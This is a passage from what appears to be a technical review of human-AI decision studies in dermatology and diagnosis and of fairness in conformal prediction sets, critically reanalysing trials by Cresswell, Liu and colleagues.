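Tschandl and colleagues also tested what happens when the model is wrong. Whenever it gave the right diagnosis the highest probability, they switched the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest instead. For the 155 people in this part of the study, a median gain of 9.5 points became a median loss of 6.3. Doctors at every level of experience did worse, even though the display showed all seven possible diagnoses, including the right one.

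### Gains by experience

In Tschandl and colleagues' study, less experienced people tended to gain more from the probabilities, but the link was weak. The correlation between experience and gain was −0.18, so experience accounts for only about 3% of the variation in gains. The least experienced changed 26% of their first diagnoses, while the most experienced changed 15%. Experts gained 13 points on pictures they were unsure about and nothing on those they were sure of. The researchers used how quickly people answered as a rough measure of sureness.

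In a later study with the same seven diagnoses, gains fell more steeply as clinicians' competence rose. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, had 41 clinicians diagnose lesions with and without the probabilities from a newer model, PanDerm. Average accuracy rose from 69% to 80% with the model's help. Clinicians with low competence gained 17 percentage points, those with medium competence 12, and those with high competence six. The groups were small, with 11 people in the lowest and nine in the highest. PanDerm alone scored 81%, so a clinician who always took its first choice would have done about as well as the average clinician did with its help.

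Yan and colleagues also compared doctors with different training, using photographs of 128 skin conditions. With PanDerm's help, the share of cases in which generalists listed the right diagnosis among their top three rose by 16.5 percentage points, compared with 10.3 points for dermatologists and dermatology trainees. The generalists changed their diagnoses more than twice as often as the dermatology group.

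Some of this pattern is arithmetic, since a person who is already right 90% of the time can't gain 17 points. Whether a tool helps less skilled people more can also depend on the scale. When given single suggestions in Groh and colleagues' study, dermatologists and primary-care doctors both gained nine percentage points on their first diagnosis. Relative to where they started, however, dermatologists improved by a third and primary-care doctors by more than two thirds. The odds ratio was also lower for dermatologists, at about 1.5 compared with 1.9 for primary-care doctors.

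The quality of the tool could also matter more than the doctor's training. Groh and colleagues gave some doctors an artificially improved version that was right 84% of the time. Primary-care doctors using this version were four points more accurate than dermatologists working without help, while those using the ordinary version were five points less accurate.

How much doctors gain may depend on their experience with the kind of case as well as their years in practice. Specialists in internal medicine gained most from AMIE, compared with search, on neurological cases. Their lists included the final diagnosis 51% of the time with AMIE and 37% with search. On children's cases, they included it 30% of the time with AMIE and 33% with search, and AMIE's own lists were also weakest on these cases. There were only 42 neurological cases and 33 children's cases, so these differences could easily be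 due to chance.

### Gains by the patient's sex and skin tone

Patients have more at stake in a diagnosis than doctors do, so it matters which patients get the better diagnoses. In the Swiss trial, the list may have helped female patients but not male patients. Hautz and colleagues had planned to analyse the sexes separately, but only as an exploration.

| Different diagnosis within 14 days | Usual care | With the list | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
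|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 13% | 7% | 0.52 (0.29 to 0.92) |
| Men | 6% | 7% | 1.19 (0.56 to 2.54) |

Under usual care, women's diagnoses changed about twice as often as men's, but the gap disappeared in the periods when doctors were given lists. Hautz and colleagues, who call the finding unexpected, suggest that women more often arrive with vague symptoms that are hard to diagnose, which would give lists more room to help. The test for a difference between the sexes gave p = 0.045 for changed diagnoses, 0.061 for the main outcome and 0.97 for unplanned care. One result just under the usual threshold, in a trial with no overall effect, justifies little more than checking for the difference in another trial.

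The evidence on skin tone points towards a wider gap. The pictures in Groh and colleagues' study were split about equally between light and dark skin. Without help, both dermatologists and primary-care doctors were three to five percentage points less accurate on dark skin, depending on the group and the measure. The gap was seven points for primary-care doctors who saw mostly white patients.

The researchers had chosen a model that was about equally accurate on all skin tones. Primary-care doctors still gained less from its suggestions on dark skin, and the gap in their accuracy between light and dark skin grew by about five points (p = 0.008 for the first diagnosis, 0.048 for the list). The gap did not clearly widen among dermatologists.

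Groh and colleagues' tentative explanation is that a suggestion prompts doctors to consider a disease, and generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. Lyme disease, for example, typically causes a red or pink ring on light skin, but the ring may look brown, black or purple on darker skin. A doctor who has seen only the red ring can't easily tell a good suggestion from a bad one. If this is right, a list of several diseases could make matters worse for patients with dark skin, because the doctor would have more to rule out. The study didn't test this, because its tool never suggested more than one disease.

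## Which groups gain: the 2025 trial on age and gender

Like the skin-disease tool that Groh and colleagues tested, prediction sets could help some groups more than others. The usual proposal for making the sets fair is equalized coverage, in which every group's sets contain the correct label equally often. A trial with 600 people suggests that equalizing coverage can make the gains more unequal, though the researchers' conclusions are stronger than the evidence supports.

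### The case for equal coverage

The trials described so far used marginal sets, which are conformal sets with one threshold for everybody. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) show in *With Malice Towards None* that coverage can then differ between groups. They used survey data on 15,656 Americans to predict how much each person used medical services. Their model predicts a number, so it gives a range instead of a list of labels, but coverage works the same way. With one threshold and a 90% target, the ranges contained the true value for 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people, so anyone who relied on the stated 90% would have trusted the ranges for white people slightly too much.

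To fix this, they split the calibration cases by group and calibrate each part separately, so every group has its own threshold. In the survey, this brought coverage to 90.4% and 90.2%. When applied to labels, the method produces group-calibrated sets, which technical papers call Mondrian or conditional sets.

Suppose a model gives a photograph the scores guard 0.55, officer 0.25, repairman 0.12 and laborer 0.08. These invented thresholds show how the set then depends on the group of the person in the photograph:

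| Threshold | Lowest score that enters the set | Set |
|---|---|---|
| One for everybody | 0.20 | guard, officer |
| Group that is easy for the model | 0.40 | guard |
| Group that is hard for the model | 0.07 | guard, officer, repairman, laborer |

The hard group needs a lower cut-off because the model often gives its correct labels low scores.

In the survey, separate calibration also made the ranges unequal in length. Both groups had ranges of 2.91 units before, and afterwards the ranges averaged 2.74 units for non-white people and 3.15 for white people. Romano and colleagues anticipate the objection that unequal lengths are unfair. They answer that a longer range shows the decision maker that the model's predictions are less certain for that group, and that hiding this would also hide the reason to collect more data or measure better features. They suggest that ranges equal in both coverage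 and length could count as truly fair treatment.

This is a strong argument about honesty, because a designer who states 90% coverage for everybody should not deliver 87% to some people. But Romano and colleagues deliberately separate the statistical task from the policy decision that follows, so their argument doesn't show that people will make equally good decisions for each group. The method also requires knowing each person's group, information that the law sometimes forbids decision makers to use.

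### Why longer sets could undo the benefit

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, predicted that equal coverage across groups would make decisions less fair. Their earlier trial had found that sets helped with some kinds of household object and did harm with others, and they wanted to know whether sets could also help some groups of people and harm others. If a model is less accurate for one group, marginal sets will tend to cover that group too rarely, and the only way to raise its coverage with the same model is to add labels to its sets. The other group's sets get shorter, because their coverage was higher than necessary. If people benefit mainly from short sets, the group that was already better served gains more.

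The photographs of people at work show the trade-off. With marginal sets, coverage differed by 11.4 percentage points between the best and worst covered age groups. Group calibration cut this to 2.6 points, but the gap in average set size rose from 0.75 labels to 3.16. The remaining coverage gap may be noise, because the test data included only 91 photographs of people over 65. With so few, measured coverage would typically differ from the true figure by about three points.

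Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), two of whom worked on the trial, prove in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* that groups cannot in general have both equal coverage and equal set sizes. They first consider a single threshold for all groups, set with plenty of calibration data. Let p_g be group g's share of the population and ε_g its coverage minus the target. The products p_g × ε_g then add up to zero over all groups. If coverage is eight percentage points below the target for a fifth of the population, it must be two points above the target on average for the rest.

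Setting a separate threshold for each group brings every ε_g to zero, but raising a group's threshold can only lengthen its sets. If the groups that need higher thresholds already have longer sets at a common threshold, their sets will still be longer once coverage is equal. A designer can instead choose thresholds that give every group the same average set size. If that size lies between the groups' average sizes under equal coverage, some groups get less coverage than they need and others get more.

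The condition about which groups already have longer sets matters. If a model is often confidently wrong about a group, that group's sets will be short and have low coverage. Raising the group's threshold might then bring its set sizes closer to those of other groups.

The proof also doesn't show which inequality harms decisions more. Suppose a hard group's sets contain the correct label 82% of the time. If people choose it from 80% of those sets and find it on their own for 20% of the others, they are right 69% of the time. Group calibration raises coverage to 90% but makes the sets longer. Accuracy will rise only if people still choose the correct label from at least 75% of the sets that contain it.

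Cresswell and colleagues propose equalized set size as the rival standard. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, write it as E[|C(x)| | x in group a] = c for every group a, which means sets have the same average number of labels in each group. They call both standards procedural because each describes the sets rather than the decisions people make with them. They judge substantive fairness by whether the sets improve accuracy by similar amounts for every group.

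An experiment on a different kind of advice shows why decisions need a separate test. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) asked people to estimate others' scores on a mathematics test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, and the average score of similar people. When that average combined men and women, participants predicted lower scores for women on average, although women had done better. When participants saw separate averages for men and women, the gap between their predictions for the two groups almost disappeared. Gillis and colleagues call the results preliminary. In their setting, advice that took gender into account made people's judgments more equal, the opposite of what Cresswell and colleagues expected from group-calibrated sets.

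### Three tasks and four arms

Cresswell and colleagues pre-registered two hypotheses. The first was that prediction sets can cause disparate impact, meaning that accuracy improves more for some groups than for others. The second was that group-calibrated sets cause more disparate impact than marginal sets do. The groups are made up of the people whom participants classified, not the participants.

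In the first task, participants saw a photograph from the FACET dataset for one second and chose the person's occupation from 20 options, such as "hairdresser" or "guitarist". Annotators had labeled each person's apparent age as under 25, 25 to 65, over 65, or unknown. In the second task, participants read a short biography from the BiosBias dataset and chose the person's occupation from ten options. The dataset's creators had inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. In the third task, participants heard a recording of about four seconds from the RAVDESS dataset, in which 12 women and 12 men act out eight emotions using the same short phrases. Participants could replay the recording as often as they liked.

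Each task had 200 participants from Prolific, split at random into four arms of 50. One arm saw no sets, and the others saw average-k sets, marginal sets or group-calibrated sets. After 20 practice cases, each person answered 50 test cases, for a total of 30,000 answers across all tasks. As in the 2024 trial, people could answer outside the set and saw the correct label after every answer. The screen showed the expected coverage but no scores. Pay averaged £9.75 an hour, with a bonus of one penny for each correct test answer. More than half the participants were in their twenties, and only ten were 60 or older.

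Average-k sets vary in size, but the designer fixes their average size, k, instead of their coverage. The method pools the scores of every label for every calibration case, so 1,000 biographies and ten occupations give 10,000 scores. For an average of 1.5 labels per set, the designer chooses the cut-off that leaves 1,500 scores above it. A new biography's set contains every occupation that scores above that cut-off.

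This method has the lowest possible error rate for a given average size, but it doesn't guarantee coverage. Cresswell and colleagues therefore searched for the k that gave 90% coverage on separate data. Average-k sets tuned this way closely resemble the simplest conformal sets, which also keep every label above a fixed score. The conformal sets in the trial used more complex scoring rules.

The next table shows the sets' properties on the test data. A gap is the highest group value minus the lowest.

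| Task | Sets | Coverage | Average size | Coverage gap (points) | Size gap (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Average-k | 90.2% | 2.52 | 5.8 | 1.10 |
| Photographs | Marginal | 89.7% | 2.62 | 11.4 | 0.75 |
| Photographs | Group-calibrated | 90.0% | 2.76 | 2.6 | 3.16 |
| Biographies | Average-k | 88.2% | 1.52 | 3.3 | 0.01 |
| Biographies | Marginal | 89.8% | 1.69 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| Biographies | Group-calibrated | 89.1% | 1.70 | 0.0 | 0.43 |
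| Voices | Average-k | 91.4% | 1.97 | 2.8 | 0.12 |
| Voices | Marginal | 90.8% | 1.94 | 3.9 | 0.07 |
| Voices | Group-calibrated | 91.4% | 2.01 | 0.6 | 0.71 |

In every task, group calibration produced the smallest gap in coverage between groups and the largest gap in set size. The model's accuracy varied most on the photographs, where it differed by 22.2 percentage points between age groups. It differed between genders by 7.8 points on voices and 2.7 on biographies.

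### Measuring unequal gains

The simplest measure of a group's gain is its accuracy in an arm with sets minus its accuracy in the control arm. Disparate impact is then the largest group gain minus the smallest. On the photographs, it was 1.77 percentage points with average-k sets, 3.23 with marginal sets and 6.25 with group-calibrated sets. Cresswell and colleagues offer these figures only for intuition, because the figures are computed as if all answers were independent, even though each person gave 50.

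Cresswell and colleagues' formal analysis uses odds ratios. Each is a group's odds of answering correctly with the sets divided by its odds in the control arm, so a value of 1.4 means the sets raised the odds by 40%. Dividing one group's odds ratio by another's gives a ratio of odds ratios, which is 1 when both groups gained equally on this scale. For each arm, they report the largest such ratio between any two groups.

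The choice of scale can decide which group appears to gain more. Suppose that sets raise accuracy from 50% to 60% for a hard group and from 80% to 88% for an easy one. The hard group gains more in percentage points (10 against 8), but the easy group has the higher odds ratio (1.83 against 1.5), which is the trial's main measure. A designer who cared about the number of mistakes avoided would use percentage points. On the photographs, both scales put the three kinds of set in the same order.

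The odds ratios come from a regression:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b(arm) + c(group) + d(arm, group) + e × (size of the marginal set)

Here b is an arm's effect for a reference group, and c allows some groups to be harder in every arm. The last term adjusts for each case's difficulty, using the size of its marginal set even for participants who saw a different set or none. The treatment-by-group term, d, allows an arm to help one group more than another. A group's odds ratio is exp(b + d), and the ratio between groups g and h is exp(d_g − d_h), so a test for unequal gains would test whether the values of d differ. The method, generalized estimating equations, also accounts for correlation between answers from the same person.

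### Which groups gained

The table gives each group's odds ratio, followed by the largest ratio between groups. A double dagger (‡) marks an odds ratio that differs from 1 at the 5% level, and a single dagger (†) marks one that differs only at the 10% level.

| Task and group | Average-k | Marginal | Group-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, under 25 | 1.19 | 1.34† | 1.37‡ |
| Photographs, 25 to 65 | 1.12 | 1.20‡ | 1.19† |
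| Photographs, over 65 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs, age unknown | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| **Largest ratio, photographs** | 1.11 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, women | 1.91‡ | 1.46‡ | 1.91‡ |
| Biographies, men | 1.42‡ | 1.63‡ | 1.44‡ |
| **Largest ratio, biographies** | 1.34 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Voices, women | 1.32‡ | 1.34‡ | 1.43‡ |
| Voices, men | 1.30‡ | 1.36‡ | 1.12 |
| **Largest ratio, voices** | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

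The sets usually helped, with 22 of the 24 odds ratios for individual groups above 1. The two exceptions were for photographs of people over 65 and people of unknown age, where participants with group-calibrated sets had 9% lower odds of a correct answer than participants without help. The model was less accurate for these two groups, so group calibration gave them longer sets. Photographs of people under 25, for which the model was most accurate, had the largest odds ratio in every arm.

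Cresswell and colleagues conclude that prediction sets can cause disparate impact. They also conclude that the data strongly support their second hypothesis, because the largest ratio was higher with group-calibrated sets than with marginal sets in all three tasks. They advise designers to equalize set sizes rather than coverage.

### How large a ratio chance would produce

The largest ratio can't fall below 1, because the calculation always divides the larger odds ratio by the smaller. Even if the sets helped every group equally, random differences would push the estimate above 1. A value above 1 is therefore evidence of disparate impact only if it exceeds what chance would produce.

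*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) describes this problem for comparisons of a model's accuracy across groups. It shows that the usual summaries, including the ratio of the highest to the lowest value, exaggerate the true differences, especially when some groups are small. Bootstrapping, a common way to get an interval by resampling the data, doesn't solve the problem because the interval is built around an exaggerated number. In one of the paper's examples, apparently significant differences between groups were no longer significant after a correction.

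A rough calculation shows how much this matters for the two gender tasks. Each ratio combines four accuracy rates, for each gender with and without sets, and each rate rests on about 1,250 answers. The log-odds of a rate p based on n answers has a variance of about 1/(n × p × (1 − p)). If people are right 75% of the time, the variance is 1/234 for each rate. The four variances add up to 4/234, so the logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of √(4/234), or 0.13. If both genders truly gained equally, this logarithm would differ from zero by about 0.8 standard errors on average, or 0.10, and the published ratio would typically be about 1.1.

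The ratio of 1.12 for marginal sets on biographies is what we would expect if the groups gained equally, and the ratios of 1.01 and 1.02 on voices are smaller than expected. For group-calibrated sets, the same calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.99 to 1.65 for the ratio of 1.28 on voices, and about 1.03 to 1.72 for the ratio of 1.33 on biographies. Both results are near the border of statistical significance, and any real difference could be tiny or substantial.

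Having four age groups makes the problem worse, because they allow six pairwise comparisons, and the largest of six differences is more likely to be big by chance than a single one. For people aged 25 to 65, an odds ratio of 1.20 was significant at the 5% level but one of 1.19 was not, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.09 on the log scale. The test data had eight times as many photographs of this group as of people over 65, so the standard error for the older group should be almost three times as large. The older group's estimated odds ratio of 0.91 is then compatible with values from about 0.55 to 1.5, so the sets may have harmed decisions about older people, improved them or made no difference.

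If all four groups gained equally, standard errors of this size would still typically produce a largest ratio near 1.4. The observed ratios of 1.11 and 1.26 are below that, and the 1.51 for group-calibrated sets is only slightly above it. Lum and colleagues suggest correcting for sampling noise by subtracting the average sampling variance from the observed variance between groups. On these rough figures, the correction removes all the apparent inequality for average-k and marginal sets on the photographs, and more than half of it for group-calibrated sets.

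The daggers in the table mark whether a group's own gain is significant, not whether one group gained more than another. On voices, the gain with group-calibrated sets is significant for women (1.43) and not for men (1.12). This doesn't establish that women gained more, because the interval for the ratio of the two gains (1.28) includes 1. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives a confidence interval or a p-value for any of these ratios, but other researchers can calculate them from the code and data that Cresswell and colleagues have released.

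### The same cases in every arm

The true uncertainty may be larger than these estimates because the regression groups answers by person but not by case. Cresswell and colleagues drew ten fixed batches of 50 cases for each task and gave each participant one batch, so about five people in each arm answered the same cases. They did this to compare the arms on equally difficult material, and it works well for that purpose.

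Sets can help on one case and mislead on another. If a photograph's set contains a single wrong label, several participants may make the same mistake because of it, and the regression counts those mistakes as almost independent evidence. Adjusting for set size accounts for only some of the differences between cases. An average batch would have contained about three photographs of people over 65, so the results for that group in each arm come from about 160 answers to roughly 30 different photographs.

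The recordings also came from only 12 women and 12 men, so a few actors with unusually clear or unclear delivery could create a difference that has little to do with gender. To fix this, the researchers would need to record more actors rather than recruit more participants.

### Does group calibration change who gains?

Comparing marginal and group-calibrated sets directly supports the second hypothesis better than the published ratios do. On biographies, men gained more than women with marginal sets (1.63 against 1.46) but less with group-calibrated sets (1.44 against 1.91). The largest ratio does not show this reversal because it always divides the larger gain by the smaller. The ratio of women's odds to men's was 1.48 times as high with group-calibrated sets as with marginal ones, about three standard errors from no change. For voices, the figure is 1.30, about two standard errors from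 no change.

This is fairly good evidence that the calibration method affects which gender gains more, but weaker evidence that group calibration makes the gains more unequal. On biographies, the gap went from 1.12 in men's favour to 1.33 in women's. Both figures use the same control arm, so a chance error there would shift them in the same direction, and an error of less than one standard error could make the two gaps equally large.

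The average-k results on biographies are also hard to explain by set size. The average size of average-k sets differed by only 0.01 labels between women and men, but their ratio was 1.34. Marginal sets had a gap of 0.03 labels and a ratio of 1.12 in the opposite direction. The two methods also had similar coverage gaps, at 3.3 and 2.7 points. If unequal set sizes caused unequal gains, neither method should have produced much inequality, and the two should have given similar results.

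Chance may have made the marginal arm unusual, which would also weaken the evidence from its contrast with group-calibrated sets. The methods may also have differed in ways that average size doesn't capture, such as which biographies received a single label. Either way, average-k sets met the proposed standard almost perfectly here and still had the highest ratio of the three methods.

The evidence for equalized set size comes from a chart with nine points, one for each combination of task and type of set. For each combination, Cresswell and colleagues found the groups with the largest and smallest gains and compared their average set sizes. Differences in set size were correlated with differences in gain, but differences in coverage were not. For instance, with marginal sets on the voice task, coverage differed by about four percentage points between women and men, but they gained equally.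 How often people chose an answer from the set didn't explain the differences in gain either.

This pattern fits the evidence that shorter sets are easier to use. But the nine points come from only three tasks, so they aren't independent tests, and the researchers chose which groups to compare after seeing the gains. That choice affects the conclusion, because the overall size gap on the photographs was larger with average-k sets than with marginal sets (1.10 against 0.75 labels), yet average-k sets had the more equal gains. The chart also shows a strong link with the frequency of single-label sets, so Cresswell and colleagues suggest equalizing that frequency as an alternative to equalizing set size. The trial doesn't show which of the two matters, and none of its arms used sets designed to equalize either one. Liu and colleagues later compared more methods, with language models in place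 of people.

Equal gains are not the only reasonable aim. A system that helped nobody would have a perfect ratio of 1. On biographies, moving from group-calibrated to marginal sets would make the gains more equal, but by these estimates, it would lower women's odds ratio from 1.91 to 1.46 while raising men's from 1.44 to 1.63. Someone who cares most about the group that gains least could instead compare the lowest odds ratio in each arm:

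| Lowest odds ratio of any group | Average-k | Marginal | Group-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies | 1.42 | 1.46 | 1.44 |
| Voices | 1.30 | 1.34 | 1.12 |

Group-calibrated sets again do worse than marginal ones in every task, although the difference on biographies is negligible. The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, but this bias affects all three arms.

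### Sample size and agreement across tasks

Cresswell and colleagues acknowledge that some results didn't reach the 5% significance level because there were too few observations. They attribute this to uneven group sizes, which they expect in real data and consider central to fairness. Uneven sizes explain the uncertainty in the age results, though the researchers could have shown more photographs of older people and reweighted the results. The gender results were also uncertain, and group size doesn't explain that because those groups were almost equal.

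The main difficulty there is that comparing two groups' gains takes far more data than measuring the overall gain. If the groups are the same size, the difference between their gains has twice the standard error of the overall gain, so estimating it equally well takes four times as many answers. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. With 50 people per arm, that is a ratio of about 1.44, which is larger than any ratio in either gender task. Detecting a true ratio of 1.28 would have taken about 110 people per arm, even without allowing for the small number of cases and speakers.

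The researchers' second reply is that consistent results across three independent datasets provide clear evidence for both hypotheses. This consistency isn't evidence for the first hypothesis, because chance would push the largest ratio above 1 in all three tasks even if the sets helped every group equally.

The reply is better for the second hypothesis, because chance favours neither marginal nor group-calibrated sets. If both caused the same amount of inequality, group-calibrated sets would still have the higher ratio in all three tasks one time in eight. The size of the differences makes a chance result somewhat less likely than that, and the researchers had predicted the direction. These results are a good reason to doubt that equal coverage leads to equal gains, and to repeat the trial with more people and more varied cases, but they do not establish equal set size as the better standard.

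## Language models in place of participants: testing more ways to build sets

The 2025 trial on age and gender tested only three kinds of set, partly because each extra kind means paying more people. Liu and colleagues used language models instead of people to compare more methods. A model answered 60,000 questions about biographies for 82 cents, whereas Cresswell and colleagues had paid £1,500 for 30,000 answers. Two of the six researchers on Liu's team had also worked on that trial, so the new study is not fully independent of it.

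### Five ways to build a set

All five methods aimed for 90% coverage. Two came from the 2025 trial: marginal sets, with one threshold for everybody, and group-calibrated sets, with one for each group. Liu and colleagues added three more:

- Group-clustered sets put groups with similar model scores together and use one threshold for each cluster of groups. Each threshold then rests on more data, but coverage can differ between groups in the same cluster.
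- Label-clustered sets use a separate threshold for each cluster of labels, such as occupations that the model finds about equally hard to recognise. The thresholds are the same for everybody, so the designer doesn't need to know anyone's age or gender.
- Backward sets start from a limit on the number of labels, and the coverage follows from that limit.

Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, developed label clustering to even out coverage between labels. When they built ordinary conformal sets for ImageNet photographs with a 90% target, the sets contained the correct label for 99.2% of flamingos but only 50.8% of water jugs. A separate threshold for each label would fix this if every label had plenty of calibration cases. With only ten cases for a label, there is an 11% chance that its true coverage will be below 80%. Label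 clustering pools the data of similar labels in five steps:

1. Set aside part of the calibration data for forming the clusters. Liu and colleagues used 30%.
2. For each label, collect the values of s (low when the model rated the correct label highly) from the cases where that label is correct. Note the values below which 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of them fall.
3. Sort the labels into K clusters with similar values, using a standard algorithm called k-means. Labels with too few cases go into a separate "null" cluster.
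4. Calculate one threshold per cluster from the remaining calibration data. Labels in the null cluster get a threshold based on all of that data.
5. For a new case, include each label whose s is no higher than the threshold for its own cluster.

Suppose the threshold is 0.50 for a cluster of easy occupations and 0.90 for a cluster of hard ones. For one photograph, the model scores repairman 0.45, guitarist 0.30 and laborer 0.12, so the values of s are 0.55, 0.70 and 0.88. Repairman and laborer are in the hard cluster and enter the set because their values are below 0.90. Guitarist is in the easy cluster and stays out because its value is above 0.50, even though the model scores it higher than laborer. When a photograph does show a guitarist, the model usually gives that label a much higher score.

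Ding and colleagues tested the method on tasks with 100 to 1,000 labels. Liu and colleagues used tasks with eight to 20 labels, and the biographies had about 1,000 calibration cases per occupation, so the shortage of data that motivated clustering hardly arose there.

*Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) introduced backward sets. Each label gets a score, which is low when the label fits the case. The method divides this score by the average score of the correct labels in the calibration data, with the new score included in the average. For the correct label, this ratio averages 1, so it can be 10 or more in at most 10% of cases. The set of all labels with ratios below 10 therefore has at least 90% coverage.

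The backward method moves the cut-off for each case until the set fits the size limit. A cut-off of 4 would correspond to 75% coverage. Because the cut-off varies from case to case, the guarantee holds only approximately and only for the average. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that average by treating each calibration case in turn as if it were new.

Liu and colleagues used the same limit on set size for every case in a task and raised it until the measured coverage reached 90%. With a fixed limit, the method takes the model's highest-ranked labels, so its sets are close to top-k sets. None of their backward sets contained exactly one label.

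### Four tasks, four models

Three of the tasks came from the 2025 trial: naming occupations from photographs, naming them from biographies, and recognising emotions in voices. In the fourth, the model read a profile from US census data and chose one of ten income brackets. The groups in that task were defined by race.

Each task used a different language model: Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the photographs, GPT-4o mini for the biographies, GPT-4o audio for the voices, and Qwen2.5-7B for the income profiles. Each model answered every test case in its task without a set and with each of the five kinds of set, four to eight times per version.

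Liu and colleagues measure unequal gains as the trial did, with the largest ratio of odds ratios between groups, but they subtract 1 and write the result as a percentage. A ratio of 1.26 becomes an excess ratio of 26%, and 0% means that all groups gained equally. They also add the adoption rate to the regression.

### The check against people

Before trusting the models on new methods, Liu and colleagues compared their excess ratios with those from the human trial:

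| Task | People, marginal | People, group-calibrated | Model, marginal | Model, group-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 26% | 51% | 9% | 38% |
| Biographies | 12% | 33% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| Voices | 1% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

Group-calibrated sets have the higher excess ratio in all three tasks, with both people and models. The difference is much smaller with models than with people on biographies, and much larger on voices. If chance decided which kind of set had the higher ratio with models, the order would match the one found with people in all three tasks one time in eight.

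Liu and colleagues also report that the check failed when they used the trial's own regression, which has no term for adoption. The order on biographies was reversed, at 27.4% for marginal sets and 9.9% for group-calibrated ones. They give this mismatch as a reason for adding the term. Agreement with results from people is normally weak evidence when the analysis was chosen because it produced that agreement.

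Excess ratios can be calculated directly from the published accuracies, without any regression. For marginal and group-calibrated sets respectively, they are about 7% and 35% on photographs, 7% and 9% on biographies, and 8% and 70% on voices. The ratio is higher for group-calibrated sets in all three tasks, so this order doesn't depend on the added term, and it is unclear where the reversed result came from. However, the two figures for biographies are so close that this task adds little support.

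People and models also sometimes differed in which groups gained most. With marginal sets, people's accuracy rose more on men's biographies, while GPT-4o mini's rose more on women's. On photographs of people of unknown age, group-calibrated sets seemed to make participants slightly less accurate but raised the model's accuracy from 74.6% to 78.3%. For both people and models, group-calibrated sets helped most with photographs of people under 25, and helped more with women's voices than with men's. The human ratios are too uncertain to be a precise standard, so even a close match in size could have been due to chance.

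### The fairest and the most useful sets

This table gives the excess ratio for every method:

| Sets | Photographs | Biographies | Voices | Income | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 9.0% | 6.9% | 10.5% | 19.4% | 11.5% |
| Group-calibrated | 37.7% | 8.1% | 79.2% | 17.5% | 35.6% |
| Label-clustered | 13.5% | 1.6% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| Group-clustered | 14.5% | 12.5% | 110.3% | 23.1% | 40.1% |
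| Backward | 8.5% | 0.3% | 17.0% | 19.7% | 11.4% |

The next shows how often the language model was right:

| Sets | Photographs | Biographies | Voices | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 79.0% | 21.1% | 14.7% |
| Marginal | 76.9% | 80.7% | 44.3% | 20.4% |
| Group-calibrated | 77.1% | 81.0% | 44.6% | 14.9% |
| Label-clustered | 78.8% | 79.7% | 46.2% | 18.7% |
| Group-clustered | 77.2% | 81.1% | 42.9% | 19.0% |
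| Backward | 75.5% | 79.4% | 39.2% | 15.0% |

Liu and colleagues describe backward and label-clustered sets as the fairest on average, and label-clustered sets as the more useful of the two. Label-clustered sets were more useful than backward sets in all four tasks. However, the fairness claim needs qualifying, because backward sets were no fairer on average than ordinary marginal sets.

Backward sets also raised accuracy by less than two points in three of the four tasks. This may explain their excess ratio of 0.3% on biographies, since when sets hardly help anyone, there is little benefit to be spread unequally. The small effect also fits the 2024 finding that people benefit most from single labels, which backward sets never provided.

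Differences of 30 points in the excess ratio on the voice task may not reflect real differences between methods. The biography and voice tasks each had two genders and two clusters, so group clustering gave each gender its own threshold, just as group calibration does. On voices, the two methods had the same coverage (87.5%) and almost the same difference in set size between women and men (0.59 and 0.58 labels), yet their excess ratios were 110% and 79%.

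Liu and colleagues resampled their results 1,000 times to measure the uncertainty, and they describe the resulting standard errors, between 0.16 and 1.5 percentage points, as small. These appear to be standard errors of the resamples' average, which shrink as a researcher runs more resamples, however uncertain the result itself is. For backward sets on biographies, the estimate was 0.3%, but the resamples averaged 6.5% with a reported standard error of 0.16 points, which is too small for random variation to explain the gap.

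If this reading is right, the printed errors are too small by a factor of the square root of 1,000, or about 32. The typical error for marginal sets would then be about seven points on biographies and 35 on voices. There would still be some evidence that group-based thresholds made gains less equal on voices, but not enough to rank the methods on biographies.

### Equal coverage or equal size

For each task, Liu and colleagues plotted the excess ratio of the five methods against the coverage gap between groups and drew a line through the points. All four lines sloped downwards, so methods with more equal coverage tended to produce less equal gains. All four sloped upwards when they plotted the excess ratio against the gap in set size. They call equalized coverage "actively inequitable" and conclude that designers should make set sizes equal.

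Each line is based on only five points. The correlation between the size gap and the excess ratio, calculated from the published tables, is 0.93 for photographs, 0.80 for biographies and 0.97 for voices, but 0.03 for income.

Even the high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. On biographies and voices, three methods had size gaps of at most 0.05 labels, while the two group-based methods had gaps above 0.4. The correlation there mostly compares methods that use gender with methods that don't, so it can't show whether set size caused the difference. The two group-based methods were also nearly identical on biographies and voices. On photographs, the correlation falls to about 0.59 without the group-calibrated sets.

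Income is the only task that no human trial has tested, and its results support equal set sizes the least. Group-calibrated sets had four times the size gap of marginal sets but a slightly lower excess ratio. The five methods' coverage gaps ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 points, so the downward line depends on differences of a point or less.

The income task's comparison is also flawed, because the printed prompts include the person's race only when the model is given a set. The measured gain for each race therefore combines the effect of the set with the effect of telling the model the person's race.

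### Why clustering labels might even out set sizes

Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the difference in average set size between two groups, a and b. The bound has three parts, which are easiest to understand using occupations as an example.

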